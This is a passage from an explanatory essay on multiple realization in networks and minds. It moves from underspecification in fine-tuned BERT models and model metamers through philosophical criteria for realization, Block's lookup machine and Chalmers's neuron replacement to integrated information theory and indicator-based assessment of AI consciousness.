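Trained networks can also perform alike on the usual test and differently outside it. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples, but differed in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer. On new examples of the kind used in training, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent.

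McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that mostly checks whether two sentences contain the same words will classify the first as implying the second. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

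The copies scored similarly on the ordinary test because the shortcut usually gives the right answer there. If the shortcut fails on only 1 per cent of a test's examples, a network that relies on it scores at most one percentage point lower than an otherwise identical network that gets those examples right.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data of the usual kind but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrated it with a standard model of epidemics, in which each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

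β − 1/D

per day. Suppose that the observed rate is 0.25. This fits β = 0.5 with D = 4, and it fits β = 0.35 with D = 10, so the early data can't distinguish between the two. But in the first case an infected person passes the disease to 2 others on average (βD), and in the second to 3.5. By the standard formula for this model, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 36 per cent at the peak of the second.

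D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in networks for images, language and medicine. Image classifiers that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more on corrupted ones, such as pixelated images. Networks for detecting eye disease in retinal scans also varied more when the scans came from a camera type absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues likewise tested their recurrent networks under changed conditions by giving them longer trials.

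These differences in behaviour can correspond to differences in the weights. In 2022, Jeevesh Juneja, Naomi Saphra and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of fine-tuned language classifiers, as in the experiments on loss barriers. The classifiers fell into clusters, with barriers between clusters but not within them. Tests on unusual sentences showed that the clusters also generalized differently. Classifiers in one cluster, for example, largely ignored word order, while those in another relied on grammatical shortcuts.

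Later studies varied the seed throughout a language model's training, not just in fine-tuning. PolyPythias, which Oskar van der Wal, Stella Biderman and colleagues released in 2025, adds 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The seed determined the starting weights and the order of the data. Training was generally very consistent across seeds, in performance on standard tests and in what the models learned about language, although a few runs were outliers.

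This doesn't contradict the result with BERT, because the models would be expected to agree on standard tests. The PolyPythias models are small by current standards, so they are limited evidence about the largest ones. In another 2025 study, Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and colleagues trained networks on artificial tasks and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. Results across seeds could fall into two groups, successes and failures. An average over such seeds describes a network that hardly ever occurs, much like the average of Golowasch and colleagues' model neurons.

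### Stimuli that a network treats as the same

The experiments so far changed the conditions and looked for different responses. In 2023, Jenelle Feather, Josh McDermott and colleagues instead looked for different stimuli that a network responds to in the same way, and tested whether people also perceive them as the same. They called these stimuli model metamers, after metamers in colour vision, which are lights that look identical in colour but have different mixtures of wavelengths.

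For example, when the numbers in modular addition are placed around a circle, the pairs (10, 4) and (11, 5) have the same midpoint. They are therefore metamers for a network that averages the two points in a pair, but not for one that keeps both.

To make a metamer for an image or sound network, Feather and colleagues choose a natural stimulus and record the activity it evokes at one stage of the network. They then gradually adjust noise until it evokes nearly the same activity at that stage. Since later stages receive only what that stage passes on, the network also gives the two stimuli the same label. People then try to recognize the metamer, for example by choosing one of 16 categories for an image.

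Metamers from the late stages of a network were often completely unrecognizable to people. A network might respond to a picture that looks like noise just as it responds to a photograph of a dog. Training has made such a network insensitive to differences that people notice, even if it labels ordinary photographs as well as people do. Changes to how the networks were built and trained made the metamers more recognizable, but not fully so.

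Other networks often failed to recognize a network's metamers too, and the metamers they recognized best were generally those that people recognized best. So part of what each network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task. How recognizable a network's metamers were also had little to do with how well the network did on standard comparisons with brain activity, so those comparisons can miss this kind of difference.

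If people do recognize a network's metamers, that is weaker evidence of similarity. A stage that simply copied its input would pass perfectly, because a photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself. This probably helps explain why metamers from early stages, which discard little, are usually easy to recognize. The test also misses differences that affect the network's activity but that people don't notice.

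### Why passing a test proves less than failing it

A repeatable difference in behaviour between two systems given the same treatment shows that something inside them differs, because identical systems would behave alike apart from random noise. It doesn't show how fundamental the difference is. Two crabs whose rhythms fail at different temperatures may differ only in how many channels of each type they have, whereas two copies of BERT that disagree about the doctor and the lawyer may be following different rules.

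The reverse inference fails partly because nobody can test every condition, and partly because some internal differences never affect the output. The 6x machine with weights of 2 and 3 agrees with the one with weights of 1 and 6 on every possible input. Their outputs differ only if someone changes their parts, and only for some changes. Adding 1 to the first weight makes the machines compute 9x and 12x respectively, whereas doubling that weight makes both compute 12x.

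Passing a test is better evidence that two systems work the same way if the plausible alternatives would have failed it. A network that runs the Clock and one that runs the Pizza on a single circle can both get most sums right, so those sums don't distinguish them. A sum of two numbers opposite each other on the circle, such as 10 + 4, does distinguish them, because only the Clock can solve it.

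## Do differences in mechanism make a difference to the mind?

Two crabs can differ in their conductances, and two networks can add by different steps. Whether either pair is a case of multiple realization depends on which internal differences count. If all of them did, multiple realization would be everywhere and of little interest, because no two brains are identical molecule for molecule. Philosophers have therefore looked for a criterion that excludes irrelevant differences, but they have not agreed on one.

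### Corkscrews, eyes and ferrets

Lawrence Shapiro suggested in 2000 that two things are different realizations only if they differ in properties that affect how they perform the function. By his test, two corkscrews that differ only in colour are not different realizations, and neither are a steel one and an aluminium one, because both metals do the job in the same way. A waiter's corkscrew, which levers the cork out against the rim of the bottle, and a winged one, which lifts it with a pair of toothed arms, do count as different. Even this is debatable, since both twist a screw into the cork and pull.

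Shapiro used this requirement to argue that multiple realization is less common and less useful than philosophers had assumed. Two mousetraps that share every property that matters for catching mice are one realization. If they share hardly any of these properties, like a spring trap and a glue trap, they are two kinds of thing, and scientists will find few laws that apply to both beyond the fact that they catch mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling such laws "numbingly dull".

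In 2016 Shapiro and Thomas Polger turned the requirement into a test with four conditions. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* restates them roughly as follows:

1. One science puts the two systems in the same kind.
2. Another science puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together.
4. The differences that the second science finds are distinct from the individual differences that the first science already recognizes within its kind.

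Camera eyes like ours and the compound eyes of insects pass this test. Both count as eyes because they form images, but they do so in different ways. The light-sensitive pigments in human eyes also differ chemically from person to person, but they fail condition 4 because people's colour vision varies with them.

Polger and Shapiro also applied the test to experiments in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The ferrets could see with the rewired cortex. It had developed columns of cells tuned to lines at particular angles, as visual cortex has, but the pinwheel-shaped maps of these angles were only about a quarter as dense. The ferrets also missed faint or very fine stripes that normal ferrets could detect. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the rewired cortex supports vision only to the extent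 that it resembles visual cortex, so it isn't performing the same function in a different way.

*The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* accepts the four conditions but rejects this verdict. An old or short-sighted ferret also misses fine stripes, and nobody concludes that it has some capacity other than sight. This is a good reply about function, but the argument about mechanism is weaker because it rests on the finding that cell clustering in the rewired cortex is intermediate between that in normal auditory and visual cortex. The paper concludes that the rewired cortex is a third kind, but it could also be an imperfect visual cortex.

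### A more permissive account

Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, set a weaker requirement for multiple realization. They hold that the properties of a thing's parts realize a property of the whole if the powers of the parts together give the whole the powers that define that property. For example, a potassium channel lets potassium through because of the chemical properties and arrangement of its protein subunits. Multiple realization then requires only that two things share a property that is realized by different properties of their parts.

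Gillett argues that Shapiro reached his sceptical conclusion by assuming that the realizing and realized properties must belong to the same object. In *Polger and Shapiro on realization and multiple realization*, Aizawa (2022) objects to the account of realization that Polger and Shapiro favour, though they say that their four conditions don't depend on it. Even so, *Multiple realization and evidence* finds that the two views differ over how to test for multiple realization, so the choice of account has practical consequences.

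In 2013 Aizawa described a form of multiple realization that he thought philosophers had neglected, in which differences compensate for one another. The electrical resistance of a wire is

R = ρL/A,

where ρ depends on the material, L is the length and A is the area of the cross-section. A wire that is twice as long and has twice the cross-section has exactly the same resistance. Something similar happens in the eye, where changes in the curvature of the lens can offset changes in how strongly it bends light, so that vision stays at 20/20. The weights of the 6x machine compensate in the same way.

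Compensation offers a way out of Shapiro's dilemma. A wire's length is relevant to its resistance, because lengthening the wire and changing nothing else would raise the resistance. Yet the two wires have the same resistance, and every law about resistance holds for both. A reviewer of Aizawa's paper doubted that this could happen in psychology, because mental states aren't quantities that can cancel out. Aizawa replied that some psychological properties are quantities, such as how fine a detail someone can see or how quickly they process information.

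### Applying the criteria to crabs and networks

Boone (2019) argues in *Functional Robustness* that the pyloric circuits of Prinz, Bucher and Marder are a case of multiple realization because their parts compensate for one another. He counts two mechanisms as different if some difference between them would, on its own, affect the function. He counts two performances of a function as the same if their differences don't matter to the larger system, here the animal's digestion. In one successful model circuit, the LP neuron has a large calcium-dependent potassium conductance, and in another it has none. According to Boone, removing only this conductance from the first circuit would wreck its rhythm. The second circuit keeps its rhythm without it because its other parameters differ. Boone excludes redundancy, where a spare part takes over from an identical one.

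The table compares Boone's verdict on the pyloric circuits with what the other criteria seem to imply. Only Boone's verdict comes directly from a philosopher. The other entries apply criteria to new cases, and the philosophers who proposed those criteria might disagree with the results.

| Criterion | Pyloric circuits with different conductances | The Clock and the Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro: the difference affects how the system performs the function | Passes | Passes |
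| Polger and Shapiro: four conditions | Mostly fails | Depends on how one classifies algorithms |
| Aizawa and Gillett: different properties of the parts, same property of the whole | Passes | Passes |
| Aizawa: differences that compensate for one another | Passes | Doesn't clearly apply |
| Boone: a difference that would matter if nothing else changed | Passes | Passes |

The pyloric circuits do poorly on Polger and Shapiro's test mainly because of condition 2, since neuroscientists put them all in one kind, though they might make an exception for circuits that lack a synapse. Condition 4 excludes further cases. In crabs with a stronger PD synapse, for example, LP fires later, so this difference in mechanism comes with a difference in the rhythm. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that condition 4 would probably exclude many cases in which a biological system keeps working despite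 internal changes. She suspects that the test therefore misses something interesting about how living things are organized.

Her suspicion seems right for some purposes. Predicting which circuits will fail in warm water requires knowing how their conductances differ, but much the same account explains how the rhythm arises in all of them. The permissive criteria have the opposite weakness. They would probably also count a 6x machine with weights of 2 and 3 and one with weights of 1 and 6 as different realizations, which might make multiple realization too common to be surprising.

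For the Clock and the Pizza, condition 2 is again the difficulty, because researchers disagree about whether they are different kinds of algorithm. Zhong and colleagues thought so, but Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues try to bring them under one account in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. The philosophers Danny Booth and Mark Couch had already worried that Polger and Shapiro rely too much on how scientists classify things. Polger and Shapiro replied that scientific classifications are evidence of real distinctions and, like any other evidence, can be wrong. This reply doesn't help much here, because the two algorithms take different steps but share a general strategy, and it is hard to see what further discovery would make one of these facts the right basis for classifying them.

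Condition 4 also depends on how many circles the networks use. The difference in steps affects performance when there is only one circle, because the Pizza can't add numbers on opposite sides of it, but this effect disappears with enough circles.

The networks also challenge Shapiro's claim about dull laws. McCracken and colleagues' single account of the Clock and the Pizza predicts how the number of circles grows with the modulus. This generalization is more interesting than "both add". Shapiro could answer that it holds for both only because they share a mechanism at that level of description, and so would count as a single realization there.

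### From circuits to human minds

None of these cases is a mental state. Aizawa and Gillett argue that different neural properties often realize the same psychological property in humans, both between people and within one person. Much of their evidence comes from V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Macaques differ in how the cells that respond to lines at different angles are arranged, and in the size of the columns of cells that favour one eye. Even in adult animals, a small share of the tiny spines where neurons receive many of their inputs appear or disappear over a few months.

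Aizawa and Gillett acknowledge that nobody can yet link such variations to a particular psychological property. Goaillard and colleagues looked for a comparable link in the pyloric rhythm and found that some internal differences correlated with differences in the output. Some differences in V1 could likewise correlate with differences in sight.

It also matters whether realization is transitive. Suppose the channels in a neuron realize its pattern of firing, and the firing helps realize a mental state. If realization is transitive, the channels help realize the mental state too, and human neurons that compensate as crab neurons do would be enough for mental states to be multiply realized. *Multiple realization and evidence* reports that the two accounts of realization lead to different answers about whether the channels help realize the mental state.

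### A machine that looks up its replies

So far, two systems have counted as sharing a function if they produced the same rhythm or the same sums. Polger and Shapiro deny that matching output is enough for minds, because two systems can behave alike in the same circumstances without sharing the psychological function behind the behaviour. Ned Block published a well-known argument for a similar view in 1981.

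Block imagined a machine that has to pass as human in an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. Its replies are as good as a person's, but Block held that it has no intelligence at all and that the only intelligence on display is the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

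The difference would show if someone altered the machine's insides. Suppose the judge mentions a nut allergy and later asks for recipes. A person's belief about the allergy affects every recipe they suggest, so forgetting it may change all their suggestions. Block's machine stores each reply as a separate entry, so changing one entry changes only what the machine would type at one point in one conversation.

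No one could build this machine. If the judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 30 turns, the machine would need replies for about 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking the definition of intelligence as a capacity to behave in certain ways, and one possible exception refutes a definition. Another objection was that the intelligence of any programmed machine would belong to its programmers. Block disagreed, because a machine that could reason its way through situations its programmers had not foreseen would have intelligence of its own.

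The size of the table does matter for what we can infer from behaviour. A language model with a trillion weights can't store 10⁹⁰ replies, so if it converses well on almost any subject, it must produce most of its replies by some more compact method. Good conversation therefore rules out Block's machine in practice, but not every other method that we might hesitate to call intelligent. For a small task, though, a lookup table is practical. Addition modulo 12 needs only 144 entries, and a network that had memorized them all would give the same answers as the Clock.

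Functionalists can agree with Block about his machine, because its position in its lookup table lacks most of the relations to other mental states that they require of a mental state. His example refutes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of how one behaves or is disposed to behave. But functionalists must still specify how closely two systems' inner organization must match. The lookup table may qualify under a loose standard, and Block and Fodor pointed out that under a strict one, even two people who say "damn" and "darn" when they stub a toe may not share a mental state.

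### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In 1995 David Chalmers argued that any system with the same organization as a human brain at a fine enough level, for example neuron by neuron, would have the same conscious experiences. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips until the whole brain was silicon. Because each chip responds to every input exactly as the old neuron would, it has the same effect on the rest of the brain, and the person goes on behaving as before.

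If the silicon brain has no experiences, the person's experiences must have disappeared during the replacement. They could have vanished all at once when surgeons replaced one particular neuron, but it would be strange if so much depended on a single cell. Or they could have faded. Halfway through, someone looking at a bright red apple might have only a dull pink experience, yet would sincerely insist that they were seeing bright red, since their brain's organization had not changed. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about their own experience.

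He had a similar argument against the possibility that silicon brains have different experiences, such as seeing blue where we see red. At some point in the series, replacing a small part of the brain would have to noticeably change what the person sees. Surgeons could then install the neural and silicon versions of that part side by side, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the apple look red, then blue, then red again, but the person would not notice, because noticing would require a change in how the brain functions.

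People can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can still see. Chalmers replied that such people's thinking is impaired, whereas the thinking in his example is, by assumption, normal. Someone who believes that experience depends on biology may reject that assumption, or accept that a person could reason normally and still be wrong about their own experience. The argument makes such views look odd but doesn't show that they are contradictory. Chalmers himself claimed only that experience follows organization as a matter of natural law.

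The argument also applies only to systems in which corresponding parts do corresponding jobs. Replacing one unit at a time could in principle turn a Clock network into an electronic copy of itself, but not into a Pizza network, because a unit that helps to multiply has no exact counterpart in a network that averages. So even if Chalmers is right, two systems that think the same thoughts by different algorithms might still have different experiences. The argument also doesn't cover the rats that ignored irrelevant sounds in different ways.

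### Could a chip do everything a neuron does?

*Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) gives reasons to doubt Chalmers's assumption that a chip could take over the whole role of a neuron. A function limits what can perform it, and the functions of neurons are much richer than Putnam could have known in 1967. Besides the firing of neurons, chemical signals, glia (the brain's other main type of cell), the timing and location of activity, and cells' ability to modify themselves all affect what a brain does. For example, some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells without needing a synapse. A chip that replaced such a neuron would have to release the gas and respond to it.

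The requirements for a chip that replaces the LP neuron grow quickly, because a chip that is good enough for one set of conditions could fail in another. A chip that copied the neuron's spikes at 11°C might put the pyloric rhythm out of step at 21°C, unless its internal currents also changed with temperature in the right way. It would also have to respond to neuromodulators. If the neuron regulates its channels according to its calcium level, the chip would need to do something equivalent over days. Grashow and colleagues did make working circuits that each paired a living neuron with a simulated one, but only in a dish, with a simple rhythm as the goal.

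Cao's argument is compatible with functionalism. If mental states depend on functional roles, and only something very like a neuron can play those roles, a functionalist should expect few non-biological minds. A natural reply is that not everything a neuron does matters to the mind. Neurons use oxygen, for example, but hardly anyone would say a chip must use the same amount to support a mind. Still, it isn't obvious which of a neuron's activities matter, because metabolism and signalling are not separate systems in the brain. Blood flow responds to neural activity, and a shortage of oxygen soon changes how neurons fire.

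How much this counts against artificial minds therefore depends on the mental state. Adding 38 and 27 seems to require very little biological detail, since a cash register can do it. Pain might require much more, but no one yet knows how to find out how much.

### Equal function, different consciousness

Some researchers deny that two systems with the same functions must have the same experiences. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form a causal whole. The measure of this integration, Φ ("phi"), is how much the system constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts would do if they were cut off from one another.

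Two pairs of switches illustrate the idea. In the first pair, each switch copies the other's previous state at every step. In the second, each switch keeps its own state. If both pairs start with switch A on and switch B off, the first alternates between on–off and off–on, while the second stays the same. Someone who looks only at every second step can't tell them apart. If random signals replace whatever A and B send each other, the first pair's state no longer depends on its earlier states. The second pair is unaffected, because its switches never sent each other anything. The full definition of Φ is far more complicated, but in this sense only the first pair is integrated.

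On this theory, consciousness requires feedback, so a network in which signals only run forwards has a Φ of zero, however well it performs. A computer that simulated a human brain in every detail would have little or no consciousness if its circuits lacked the brain's pattern of causes and effects, but hardware that physically reproduced that pattern could be conscious. The difference between the Clock and the Pizza would matter little, since neither needs feedback to add two numbers. But two pyloric circuits with the same rhythm could have different values of Φ, because Φ depends on how strongly the cells affect one another.

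In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could confirm a theory like integrated information theory, which implies that a network without feedback cannot be conscious. Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a counterpart without feedback that gives the same outputs. For example, if a single unit stores one bit by feeding back to itself, a chain of four units, each passing its activity to the next with the same weight, can reproduce that unit's first four values. The recurrent and feedback-free versions of a brain-sized network would likewise give the same answers to every question, including questions about their experiences. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do, so they could not show that only the recurrent version was conscious.

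Defenders of the theory reply that its support comes from human brains, where we have independent reason to trust people's reports. For example, it offers an explanation of why people can remain conscious after losing most of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. If the theory does well there, they argue, we may apply it to systems whose reports we can't trust. That is a reasonable way to extend a theory, but other theories can explain many of the same facts about human brains and imply something quite different about the chain. The argument of Doerig and colleagues also creates a problem for functionalists, because anyone who denies that Block's machine is intelligent already accepts that two systems can give all the same answers and still differ in mind.

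### Looking inside AI systems for signs of consciousness

Behaviour is an especially poor guide to whether an AI system is conscious, because language models learn from text in which people describe their experiences. A model can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has experiences itself. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues therefore proposed assessing AI systems by their internal organization. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, and drew up a list of 14 "indicator properties" from several scientific theories of consciousness. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, though no single property proves that a system is conscious.

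Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory. On this theory, a brain contains many specialized systems that work in parallel, and we are conscious of whatever information enters a shared workspace of limited capacity and becomes available to all of them. An assessor would look for specialized modules, a bottleneck that information competes to pass through, broadcast to all the modules, and attention that depends on the system's current state. Butlin and colleagues found only a weak case for a workspace in the language models of the time. Within each processing step, information in these models passes from earlier layers to later ones, so an early layer can't receive a later layer's results until the next step.

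They concluded that none of the 2023 systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators.

Critics dispute the working hypothesis most. Supporters of integrated information theory reject it, which is why Butlin and colleagues left that theory out. The two approaches also treat recurrence differently. One of the 14 indicators is recurrence, meaning repeated application of the same operation. The four-unit chain has this indicator because each unit repeats the previous one's operation, even though the chain has no physical feedback. Cao's argument also bears on the hypothesis, because if the relevant functions depend on chemistry and metabolism, a program could have all 14 indicators and still lack those functions.

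The theories behind the indicators are also unsettled. Supporters of rival theories helped design a large experiment whose results, reported in 2025, challenged key predictions of both global workspace theory and integrated information theory. And because the theories concern human brains, they don't specify how elaborate a workspace has to be. In an afternoon, a programmer could probably write a toy program with two modules, a small shared memory and a rule for broadcasting the memory's contents. Few people would think the program conscious, but it is hard to say which detail it lacks without knowing how closely it must match a human brain.

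Assessors also have to determine how a network is organized. They can check for some indicators, such as feedback connections, by reading its design, but a trained network may have developed a workspace that nobody designed, or may not use the one it was given. To find out, assessors would have to identify the algorithm that the network learned, and Méloux and colleagues could not single one out even in their tiny XOR network.
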